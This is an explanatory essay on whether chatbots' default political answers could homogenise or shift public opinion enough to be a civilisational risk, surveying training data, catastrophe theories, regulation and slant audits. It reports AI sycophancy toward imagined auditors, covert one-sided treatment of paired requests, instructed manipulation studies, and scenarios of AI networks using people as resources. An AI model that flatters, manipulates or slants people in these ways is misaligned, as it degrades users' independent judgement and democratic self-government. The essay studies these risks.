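# Is AI's influence on political belief a civilisational-scale risk?

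## What is the worry about AI and political belief?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini every week, and some of what they ask is political. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT explains how it tests its models for slant, gives examples of what people might ask about the border between the United States and Mexico. A user might ask neutrally how the border affects security, humanitarian needs and the economy. Someone on the right might ask about the costs of leaving it open, and someone on the left might ask, more angrily, why the country pays to militarise it.

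Suppose a million people, each on their own, put the neutral question to one of three or four chatbots this month. Each gets a few polite, fluent paragraphs. The answers raise roughly the same considerations in roughly the same order, strike roughly the same balance between migrants' safety and wages, and leave out roughly the same things. Even if every sentence is accurate, a million people have begun thinking about the border from nearly the same starting point.

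Some researchers fear that influence of this kind, repeated over many questions and years, could pull political beliefs together, or push them in one direction, far enough to damage a society's ability to govern itself and notice its mistakes. At least one developer, Anthropic, shares this concern. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, warns that nudging so many people at once could have "an outsized effect on society", and lists "a homogenization of views" among the outcomes to avoid. It also asks the model to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, because a reply then works more like a policy than a single choice.

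Newspapers and broadcasters have always framed issues for large audiences. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that chatbots differ in one important way, because a newspaper's rivals can publicly attack a slanted article, but a conversation with a chatbot is private and leaves no common text to argue over.

### How a chatbot acquires a political leaning

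A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Its developer gives it a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each next word (strictly, each "token", which is a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more likely. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model.

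A base model can continue a conservative blog as readily as a charity's press release, so it has no single opinion about immigration. But some continuations are more likely than others, depending on the text it was trained on. If that text contains more sympathetic articles about asylum than hostile ones, the model will produce sympathetic sentences more often when the prompt doesn't favour either view.

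Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good answers, then on answers that someone has ranked, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings to estimate which answers people prefer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

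new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the reward affects the model's answers. Suppose a base model opens its answer about the border with humanitarian concerns 60 per cent of the time and with security 40 per cent. If β × reward is higher by 1 for the humanitarian opening, its share rises to 80 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, to 92 per cent. A mild preference among raters, combined with a mild tilt in the training text, can therefore produce an opening that almost every user sees. The effect is limited for answers that the base model almost never produces, because multiplying a very small probability adds little to it.

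The political tilt of training text can be measured where developers publish their data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples from the training data of three open models whose pre-training collections do not overlap. Only about one in twenty pre-training documents took a political side. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a ratio of between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the post-training data, which were available for only one model, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The models' stances on eight policy issues broadly matched those in their training text, but this is a correlation in English-language data, and the study did not test whether changing the data would change the stances.

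Human raters are an obvious possible cause of the rest, but probably not the only one. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models usually favoured left-leaning statements even when trained only on truthfulness data from which the researchers had removed openly political items.

Developers also write down how they want their AI systems to handle politics. Anthropic asks its models to give balanced information on political questions and not to volunteer political opinions. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* likewise promises objectivity by default and help in exploring several perspectives. A product may add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user normally does not see. These instructions help shape the default output, which is what a system produces when nobody has told it to take a side or to persuade. Instructions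 to be balanced leave less room for slant, but someone still has to decide which views to include and how much space each deserves. OpenAI therefore counts one-sided coverage as a form of bias, and notes that an answer can be slanted even when its facts are correct.

### Why rival products may sound alike

Several factors make chatbots from competing companies more alike. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data, especially collections derived from the public archive Common Crawl, the shared training task of predicting the next word, and similar methods of post-training. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, add that models may learn from text that other models wrote. They also point out that current rating methods tend to apply a single standard of quality, so an answer that some people love and others dislike gets no credit for serving the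 first group. How much each factor contributes is unclear, because companies keep most details of their training secret.

Collecting different data might not help much. The collections that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way on all eight policy issues, although some leaned more strongly than others. Fortier and colleagues think that sameness begins in pre-training and that later stages mostly reveal or amplify it. In one of their experiments, they added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to a model's post-training examples, but the model kept comparing time to a river. It adopted the new metaphor only after five to seven repetitions. The experiment tested metaphors, not political views, but it suggests why adding a little variety late in training may change less than a developer hopes.

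Other forces favour variety among models. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on identical preference data, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". Differences between base models can therefore persist after identical preference training. Commercial pressure may also favour variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that companies selling AI for scientific discovery need models that explore unusual ideas, but they doubt that this pressure extends to government communications, legal work or everyday conversation, where people often prefer a safe and consistent answer.

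### Converging and shifting

Worries about "everyone thinking the same" usually conflate two changes. Homogenisation is a fall in the spread of opinions across a population, and a directional shift is a movement of the average opinion towards one side. Either can happen without the other. If five people rate their support for a stricter border policy from 0 to 100, homogenisation would bring their ratings closer together, while a directional shift would raise or lower their average.

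| | The five ratings | Average | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 24 |
| Homogenisation only | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 12 |
| Directional shift only | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 24 |
| Both | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 55 | 12 |

In the homogenisation row, everyone has moved halfway towards 50. A poll that reported only the average would show no change. In the directional row, everyone has moved up by 10, so they disagree with each other as much as before. In the last row, all five have moved halfway towards 60, so they converge and the average moves as well.

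The distinction matters for remedies. Removing any left or right slant from every chatbot would deal with the directional worry, but a perfectly centrist chatbot could still make people's political views more alike. A population's views can also shift a long way while people disagree as much as before.

A 0 to 100 scale also misses changes in framing, meaning how people describe a problem and which solutions seem legitimate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are concerned about these changes, and say they do not expect AI to convert populations to one ideology. Two people could stay at 10 and 90 on the border question but come to argue from the same few considerations and lose sight of others. That would narrow debate without homogenising opinion in the sense defined above, and an ordinary opinion poll would not detect it.

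### Neighbouring problems

Deliberate persuasion is a separate matter from a chatbot's default output. If a campaign instructs a chatbot to win votes, investigators can in principle find out who gave the instruction. Default output may lean politically without anyone having told it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Even if a company kept that promise completely, its chatbot could still lean for the reasons given above. Experiments in which researchers order a model to persuade are useful mainly as an upper bound on the effect ordinary use might have.

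False content is a separate worry. In January 2024, automated calls in a synthetic version of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them not to vote in the primary. Fact-checkers can expose a fake like that, but they have much less to work with when a chatbot's answer is accurate and its effect comes from which facts it includes and emphasises.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user, works against homogenisation. If a chatbot encouraged each of the five people above in the view they already held, they might end at 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, with the same average but further apart. The same product can have both tendencies, perhaps on different topics, and only measurement can establish their net effect on a population.

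### How large a harm?

Researchers use several labels for large harms, and the boundaries between them are loose. A societal-scale harm damages the institutions or public life of a whole society, but the society may recover. A global catastrophe seriously damages human well-being across the world, though recovery is usually possible. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through a state from which humanity cannot recover.

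"Civilisational-scale" has no agreed definition. Here it means a realistic chance of severe and lasting damage to most of humanity's capacity to govern itself and correct its errors. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe it, this capacity requires that citizens can form, contest and revise their beliefs, and that institutions can register those beliefs, act on them and answer for the results. The definition excludes a narrowing of debate in one country, which would not affect most of humanity, and a worldwide change that faded within a few years. The damage need not involve extinction or be strictly permanent, and it could build up gradually, a possibility that some philosophers defend.

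### The argument in five links

To get from similar answers about the border to a risk of that size, an argument needs all of the following.

1. The systems say similar things. On disputed questions it must make little difference which chatbot a person opens. If one product had nearly all the users, its own consistency would be enough.
2. Use changes minds. People must come away from ordinary conversations with views they would not otherwise have held, and the change must outlast the conversation.
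3. The changes add up across a population. Enough people must ask about politics, or absorb it from answers about other things, and their movements must not cancel out.
4. The result is harmful. This needs its own argument, because a person who changes her mind after a chatbot explains a complicated policy may be better informed. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, distinguish three grounds for objecting to such influence: it may tilt political support undemocratically, it may crowd out influences that track the truth, or it may bypass people's own reasoning.
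5. The result is hard to reverse. Something must stop voters, journalists, rival companies or the developers themselves from undoing it.

A failure at any link weakens the whole chain. As an illustration, if each of the five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. Most of the links are also matters of degree, so a weak one may reduce the harm without eliminating it. If only the last link failed, a society could still suffer some years of narrower debate and worse decisions before it recovered, which would be a societal-scale harm and a good reason to act.

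## Can a slow change in belief be a civilisational risk?

Several philosophers and AI researchers think a catastrophe can happen without anyone dying, and some think it can happen gradually. A slow change in belief could therefore in principle count as a catastrophe, as nuclear war or an engineered plague would. These writers disagree about what has to go wrong, but most require much more than a change in opinion.

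### Catastrophes without deaths

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's long-term potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one where civilisation survives intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

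Ord divides dystopias further by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a minority imposes the arrangement it wants on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement, but each person has reason to go along with it as long as the others do. In a desired dystopia, most people want it. A slow change in belief would most naturally lead to a desired dystopia, because people whose views had drifted together would not feel oppressed and might say in a survey that they were content.

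That makes the idea hard to apply. Somebody has to judge the world bad against the wishes of the people who live in it, and that judgement depends on a moral theory. A utilitarian who considers how much happiness the future could have held might condemn a permanent version of today's most comfortable countries, while someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might see little wrong with it.

Ideas spread for many reasons besides their truth, but Ord argues in *The precipice* that truth counts for more where people encourage rigorous and rational debate. Encouraging such debate may therefore be one way to avoid a dystopian future. If chatbots narrowed debate, they would weaken that protection, though this is far from showing that they would produce a dystopia.

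A different definition would include more cases. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If a narrowing of opinion halved humanity's chance of a very good future without ruling one out, humanity would keep its potential but lose a large part of its expected value.

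### How values could set hard

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason why a bad set of values might never change. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to glass that is still hot enough to shape but may at some point cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, identifies three claims this argument depends on and calls all of them contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity.

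MacAskill's later *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in happens at a particular time if, before then, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, and afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Under this definition, values can be locked in even if the people in power are still able to change their minds.

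He argues that values have kept changing so far because rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human thinking work, could remove these sources of change. A dominant government could write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. It could put the police and the armed forces under that AGI, store copies in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Digital rulers would not age. The designers of new minds could choose what those minds want, so citizens would sincerely support the regime and it would hardly need to watch them.

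Leaders' hold on power need not be firm at first. If they can secure ten years in power, they may use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Value lock-in could be a catastrophe even if nobody died. But most of the mechanisms for it involve someone who wants to make society's values permanent and has the power to do so, and ordinary chatbot use provides neither the intent nor the power. The definition also concerns the values of powerful actors, so a public consensus on border policy would matter only if it shaped what governments and companies valued.

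A modest shift in political opinion could last if it happened to be in place when people designed institutions that AGI would enforce. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have influenced the very long-term future in a similar way, if the liberal values they wrote into a constitution survive until the United States builds AGI and then pass into such institutions. The shift would last almost entirely because of the institutions, which could preserve a shift caused by something other than AI just as well.

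The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but it decays and people keep altering it. He adds that the central bodies MacAskill favours for protecting a plurality of values could themselves lock values in. MacAskill's later essay partly answers Hanson with the idea of reloading a saved original, since no nation can consult a saved copy of its founders. But this works only where someone has built such a system, and public opinion today is much more like the changing values of a nation than a stored file.

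### Damage that builds up

Ord's account fits slow change badly in one respect, because he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in sum. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this remark as typical of thinking about AI and adds a second possibility. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

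The process begins when AI systems cause local disturbances, none of them serious. These spread through the connections between economic, political and military systems, much as the failure of one power station can spread across a grid. They amplify each other, and each leaves society a little less able to correct the next. Eventually society reaches a threshold where a shock it would once have absorbed makes it collapse.

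Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have appeared. People censor themselves because they are constantly watched. Criminals have used household devices to attack power and communication networks.

Two of the threats in her story concern belief. The first is manipulation, in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda pollute public information until rational discussion is nearly impossible, and each successful attempt makes its target easier to influence next time. The second is epistemic insecurity, the loss of reliable ways to find out what is true, in which nobody can readily tell synthetic records from real ones. Institutions that used to verify claims lose their authority, and people can no longer trust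 even messages that seem to come from friends.

Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets and set off riots. Years of propaganda have left people too distrustful of each other to restore order, and governments cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, damaged belief matters a great deal, but mostly because it prevents society from repairing other damage. Without the cyberattack, the lost jobs and the wars, society would be suspicious and badly informed but would still function. The propaganda also divides people by exploiting group identities and enclosing them in separate bubbles, the reverse of homogenisation. A population whose views had converged might agree more easily on an emergency plan, though it might also have converged on a bad one.

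Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most of those economies recovered, so it is much weaker evidence that recovery would fail.

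She also answers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She thinks the complexity is realistic, and a reason to monitor for early warnings and build simulations. She leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work. Until they are located, the hypothesis can show that a gradual catastrophe is coherent, but not how close any society is to one.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

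Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any triggering event. They argue that these systems serve human interests fairly well largely because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens and people lose influence.

The paper treats cultural ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. So far, every variant has needed people to adopt it and pass it on. Some, such as recipes and currencies, spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but those that badly damaged their communities tended to disappear when the communities failed. This process provides crude, unplanned protection against the most harmful variants.

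AI could weaken it by creating ideas, passing them on and selecting among them. An idea might then spread because it is easy for AI systems to understand and reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

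AI could also produce new and more persuasive ideologies faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies took decades to build up some resistance to spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media.

In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but remain marginal within modern states. They say this outcome is not obviously bad in itself, although people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas. In the extreme outcome, culture changes faster than people can follow, and networks of AI systems use people as a resource in contests those people barely understand.

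The loss becomes nearly irreversible when it happens in several systems at once. Citizens might ask the state to protect their culture from AI, but a state with that power can also decide what its citizens hear. If the state no longer needs their taxes or labour, they have little power over it.

All this assumes that AI becomes better than people at almost everything and that competition forces firms and governments to use it, but not that opinions converge. Kulveit and colleagues expect faster cultural change to produce more extreme ideologies, which could make opinion more varied. If opinion did converge while employers still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers, most of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing would remain.

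Homogenised opinion alone is therefore not a civilisational risk on any of these accounts. It comes closest to Ord's desired dystopia, but something else would have to make that dystopia permanent. It more plausibly contributes to the risk by making a society slower to notice and resist other harms.

### A lower bar

The preprint *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines sociopolitical risks as threats to collective self-determination, meaning a society's capacity to work out its own interests and realise them through accountable institutions. A risk qualifies if it degrades how citizens form their beliefs, how institutions turn those beliefs into binding decisions, or the connection between the two.

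The definition explicitly covers homogenisation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that public agreement may come to depend less on shared evidence and more on the shared leanings of a few models. They assume that AI systems do what their developers intend, but not that AI replaces human labour, so current systems could be enough to cause this shift.

It is a much lower bar than Ord's, however, because it has no minimum size or duration. One of their examples is a citizen who uses AI to send an agency thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation, more than its staff can read. That damages the link between the public and its institutions and would count as a sociopolitical risk, but the agency might fix it within months by changing its procedures.

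They also discuss the view that societies will adapt on their own, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that AI is shortening the time available to adapt from decades to years. That is a reason to expect a difficult adjustment, but showing that adjustment would fail would require evidence that the harm also damages societies' ability to adjust.

### Three tests and a probability

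The standard for a civilisational-scale risk falls between these two bars, and it breaks down into three tests.

- **Reach.** The damage must affect most of humanity.
- **Severity.** It must seriously impair people's ability to form and revise beliefs, or their institutions' ability to act on them. A shift of a few points on a policy question fails, and so does a large shift that people make for good reasons.
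- **Permanence.** It must last for generations, or require extraordinary effort to undo. This is weaker than Ord's condition, under which recovery has to be impossible.

A risk also needs a realistic probability of passing all three tests together, since almost any harm passes them in some imaginable future.

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is also gradual. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord contrasts it with nuclear war, which carries a small risk of sudden catastrophe. Climate change builds up from the small effects of everyone's choices, and some harm is certain, so the main uncertainty is how bad it will be.

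| | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI-driven convergence of political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Passes: it affects every country | Passes: it affected nearly every country | Possible, if most people come to rely on a few similar systems |
| Severity | Passes only in bad scenarios, through famine, displacement or war | Mostly fails: many people died, but most governments kept working | Unknown: it depends on whether shared views are wrong and go uncorrected |
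| Permanence | Passes: much of the warming will last for centuries | Mostly fails: the emergency ended within a few years | Unknown: past shifts in opinion have often reversed |

Climate change is a serious candidate for a civilisational risk even though it is slow and made up of tiny contributions, so AI's influence on political belief can't be ruled out just because it is gradual. But the case for climate change's reach and permanence rests on well-understood physics, while all three of the table's entries for political belief depend on evidence about how people and institutions behave.

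The probability of severe and permanent damage is easy to misjudge because severity and permanence are linked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that convergence has a 20 per cent chance of severely damaging most of humanity's self-government, and that 5 per cent of large changes in opinion last. Multiplying these gives 1 per cent. But severe damage of this kind would, by definition, include damage to the press, elections and debates through which societies usually reverse their mistakes. If such damage lasted in 25 per cent of cases, the result would be 5 per cent. The calculation should therefore use the probability that damage lasts once it is severe, which nobody has measured.

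### How companies and official bodies classify the matter

AI developers and regulators have begun to treat influence on belief as a possible large-scale danger, though they mostly have deliberate manipulation in mind. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September of that year. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google classes this as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm, although a chatbot could in principle change beliefs in this way without anyone intending it.

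Google calls the threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security for models that cross the threshold, partly because it expects this kind of harm to develop slowly and partly because it thinks society can defend itself. In effect, Google is tentatively judging that the harm would be reversible. This may be truer of a propaganda campaign, which people can discover and expose, than of a shared slant in accurate answers.

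The company's experiments have the same focus. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which researchers told a model to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. They also tested the model without that instruction, and it used fewer manipulative tactics. King contrasts manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, with rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest. A million similar and accurate answers about the border would count as rational persuasion, however much they narrowed the range of opinion.

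Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks. It now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (the written rules for its models' behaviour), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Of these, only the Model Spec addresses the models' default output, through its commitment to objectivity.

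The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, goes further in considering unintended effects. It places influence and manipulation under malicious use, but discusses human autonomy separately under systemic risks. That discussion includes harm that nobody plans, such as people thinking less critically because they rely on AI. However, this concerns how well individuals reason, and a population's beliefs can become less varied even if each member reasons as well as before.

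European rules leave the most room for counting a slow change in belief as a risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Words like "strategic" and "targeting" fit a campaign much better than a chatbot's ordinary answers.

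But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* says signatories must also look for other risks to society as a whole, such as risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information. Its list of features that make a risk more systemic includes growth with a model's reach and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, which closely match two of the tests above. A company could therefore add homogenisation to its own list of risks.

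Treating homogenisation as a systemic risk under the AI Act would face two difficulties. First, a systemic risk under the Act must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, but homogenisation could come from mediocre models that are popular and alike. Second, each company assesses the risks from its own model. Each might find that its chatbot has only a slight tilt and judge the risk acceptable, even if all the tilts pointed the same way.

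## Do AI systems give everyone the same political message?

The argument first assumes that AI systems give similar answers to disputed questions, and the evidence supports this with qualifications. On American issues, most leading models lean left by default. But some are far more one-sided than others, and in one audit two models favoured opposite parties. Chatbots also adjust their answers to the person asking, by a lot when the user states a political identity but only slightly in the audits that used real people's accounts.

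### How researchers measure a model's politics

The simplest way to measure a model's political leaning is with a questionnaire. A researcher asks the model to respond to political statements with fixed options, such as "agree" and "disagree", and places the result on a scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with six models and three sets of questions, including 1,540 that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. All six models leaned left on all three sets. On the Pew questions that divided the parties most, each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75 to 82 per cent of the time.

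Political questionnaires require a chatbot to make choices it might never volunteer. In tests described in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. When models do answer, their choices can depend on the order of the options. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models choose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 per cent of the choices.

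The format also gives models clues about who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, 75 per cent of the time the models picked the option Democrats favour. Part of the lean that questionnaires find may therefore be sycophancy towards an imagined academic. However, Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its own behaviour may not match the computation behind it.

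Open answers are closer to real use. Researchers ask a model ordinary questions, and people or another model rate the replies for slant. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed AI answers to 10,000 Americans, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Their agreement makes the finding more credible, because a rater's own politics affects where the centre seems to be. However, a slant rating cannot distinguish an unfair answer from one that favours a side because the evidence supports it.

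Researchers can use paired prompts to test a model for political slant without defining a political centre. They make the same request about two opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and compare the replies. This works only if the subjects are comparable. If a model criticises one politician more harshly than another, the model may be slanted, or the first politician may have done worse things.

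Researchers can also place a model on the same scale as voters or politicians. This gives the score a meaning, but one that depends on the comparison group. A model that looks moderate compared with members of Congress can look strongly partisan compared with the public.

### What the models say by default

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six models with more than two dozen questions that Westwood's group had written to resemble what people ask chatbots (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in at most 30 words, with personalisation off. A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The *Post* asked every question five times and found that the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable. Business Today gives the results for four of the models, and The Decoder's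 *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the versions tested.

| Model | Left-leaning only | Both sides | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its answers. Arya did the same in half of its answers, even though its maker, the right-wing social media site Gab, advertises it as built on conservative principles.

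OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, so it probably inflated the shares of left-only answers. But it can't fully explain them, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time. The differences between models are more reliable than the shares themselves, since all six models had the same limit.

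Presenting both sides has its own problems. Gemini was the only model to produce an argument for using the American military to conquer territory. The Decoder notes that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus. Schaul reports that many scholars think middle-ground answers tend to favour whichever side is already stronger.

By this test, different chatbots mostly push their users in the same direction or not at all. Their messages still differ, because Gemini usually shows users the opposing case and GPT-5.5 usually doesn't.

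### What an average conceals

A model with a mild overall lean may still take strong positions. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court judges and American voters. The researchers told each model to play these roles in turn, voting on recent bills, deciding 59 cases, and answering 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 people.

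The models fell between Democrats and Republicans on the scale that separates the parties in Congress, and most fell between the liberal and conservative blocs on the Supreme Court. They looked much further left when compared with ordinary voters. Most resembled people who call themselves strong Democrats, and even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

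Scores varied widely by topic. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Other models also departed from their usual side on some topics. Llama was the most conservative on abortion, DeepSeek on government spending and Grok on climate. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan, with positions near those of strong Democrats on almost every topic.

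To measure consistency, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. This ranges from 0 for someone who always takes the same side to 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored about 0.8, which corresponds to taking one side on roughly 72 per cent of questions. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, or roughly 82 per cent. The typical model scored close to that, so nearly a fifth of its answers were on the other side. Models could therefore share a message on some topics but not others, and an average over all topics would hide this.

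These positions matter even when they cancel out on average, because each can shift the views of people who ask about that topic. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this on 1,500 people recruited online. Each person answered four policy questions, each randomly shown with or without a chat box. The box connected to a model that the earlier analysis had found to be extreme on that topic. Nobody told the model to persuade. People asked for information in two-thirds of their messages and for the model's own position in only 3.5 per cent.

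People who had the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model favoured. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. The overall effect was no smaller among people who followed politics closely or already knew AI tools well.

The 5-point difference was measured under conditions that favoured a large effect. The researchers chose models with extreme positions and required participants to spend at least three minutes with the chatbot. People without the chatbot spent a median of 16 seconds on the question, so some of the difference may come from thinking about the subject for longer. Participants also gave their opinions straight after chatting, so the result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

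### Slant without a stated position

An AI answer can favour a side without endorsing anything. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long indictment of Christianity's teachings and institutions. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", offered a shorter criticism of particular laws and movements, and stressed how varied Muslims are. Either reply might be defensible on its own, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a slant.

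Phan and colleagues work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and at the University of California, Berkeley. Their benchmark makes many paired requests, for and against each subject, and has another model grade the replies in two ways. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the rhetoric and framing of the two replies match. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the model did what the user asked. Neither score is enough alone, because a model could match the tone of its replies by hedging everything, or get full marks for helpfulness by writing propaganda for whichever side the user named.

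| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 performed very differently in the *Post*'s test but nearly the same here. Presenting both sides in one answer is evidently a different skill from treating two opposite requests alike.

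Sentiment Consistency counts a mismatch in either direction, so a low score does not by itself show a lean to the left. Helpfulness Consistency averages single replies, so a model could score 75 per cent by helping each side 75 per cent of the time, or by helping one side every time and the other only half the time.

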